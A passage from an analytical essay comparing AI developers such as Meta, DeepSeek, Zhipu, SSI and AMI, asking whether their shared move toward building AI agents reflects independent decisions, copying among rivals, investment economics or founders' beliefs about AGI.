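| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Advertising | Cicero, Manus deal, Muse models | Research by 2022, major products later |
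| DeepSeek | AGI before profit | Founder's hedge fund, then investors | Programming and general agents | Promoted its models for agents from August 2025 |
| Zhipu | AGI | Businesses, public bodies and investors | AutoGLM | Released October 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence is near, and safety comes first | Investors | Nothing public; aims for an AI that learns jobs | Company founded June 2024 |
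| AMI | Human-level AI needs world models | Investors | Research on systems that plan actions | LeCun's design dates from 2022 |

None of these developers has rejected agents, although their leaders disagree about much else. Liang gives world models low priority, while LeCun considers them essential. Zuckerberg wants AI to serve individuals, while Zhipu sells mainly to organizations. This pattern is what one would expect if customers and technical progress were pushing all of them toward agents.

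Revenue can't be the whole reason developers build these agents, because SSI and AMI have hardly any. Fear of superintelligence isn't necessary either, since Microsoft developed business agents before it had a superintelligence team. Everyone in the table wants AGI, profit or both, and a developer who wanted neither would find it hard to raise a billion dollars.

### How much copying weakens the comparison

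Agreement among six developers is stronger evidence if they decided independently. If each had tossed its own coin to decide whether to build agents, all six would have chosen agents only one time in 64. If one had tossed a coin and the other five had copied it, all six would have chosen agents half the time, and their agreement would be no more informative than the first developer's choice alone.

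Sutskever, who has worked at several of these labs, thinks AI companies have copied one another a great deal. He told Patel that the success of building ever larger models "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. In his account, when one company makes an advance, its rivals learn that it is possible, though they may not know how it was done. They scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down.

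That knowledge changes the financial decision. Suppose an attempt to build a useful agent costs $1 billion. A company that sees a 2% chance of success must expect success to be worth more than $50 billion to justify trying, but at a 50% chance the threshold is only $2 billion. Few executives in 2016 could have identified a $50 billion market for agents. Someone who thought AGI would decide the future of humanity didn't need to, because they would have considered it worth almost any price. Once programming agents were selling, a company could justify the same investment with an ordinary sales forecast.

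Beliefs can spread between companies along with products. Suleyman took his ideas from DeepMind to Microsoft, Sutskever took his from OpenAI to SSI, and Gross went from SSI to Meta. People who disagree with their company may also leave, as LeCun did, and the remaining staff's beliefs then become more alike. Investors spread beliefs less, since many don't seem to require any particular one. NVIDIA has invested in both SSI and AMI, whose founders disagree about how to reach advanced AI, and it sells chips to their rivals, so it can do well whoever is right.

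Companies don't copy everything their competitors build, however, and usefulness seems to have determined what they copied. Few rushed to build their own Dota or StarCraft players, although OpenAI and DeepMind had shown that it could be done. Microsoft, for example, worried about falling behind in language models but not in games. Many more companies built agents once they could repair software and operate ordinary programs.

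The order of events also differs between leaders and followers. OpenAI's founders wrote about superintelligence before they started the company, and its early agents had no customers. Microsoft built business agents before it formed its superintelligence team. Meta is harder to classify, because its researchers built agents early and its chief executive said he was interested in general intelligence before the company's large push into agent products. At Microsoft, at least, the belief can't have started the work on agents, though it may affect how far the company takes that work.

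SSI and AMI are trying to lead again, in directions that most of the industry has not taken. Both have founders with strong scientific convictions and investors willing to wait years for a product, much as DeepMind and OpenAI did at the start. That fits the idea that conviction matters most before anyone has proved that an approach works. But such research doesn't require a new company. LeCun developed his ideas for years at Meta, which funded the work with advertising revenue.
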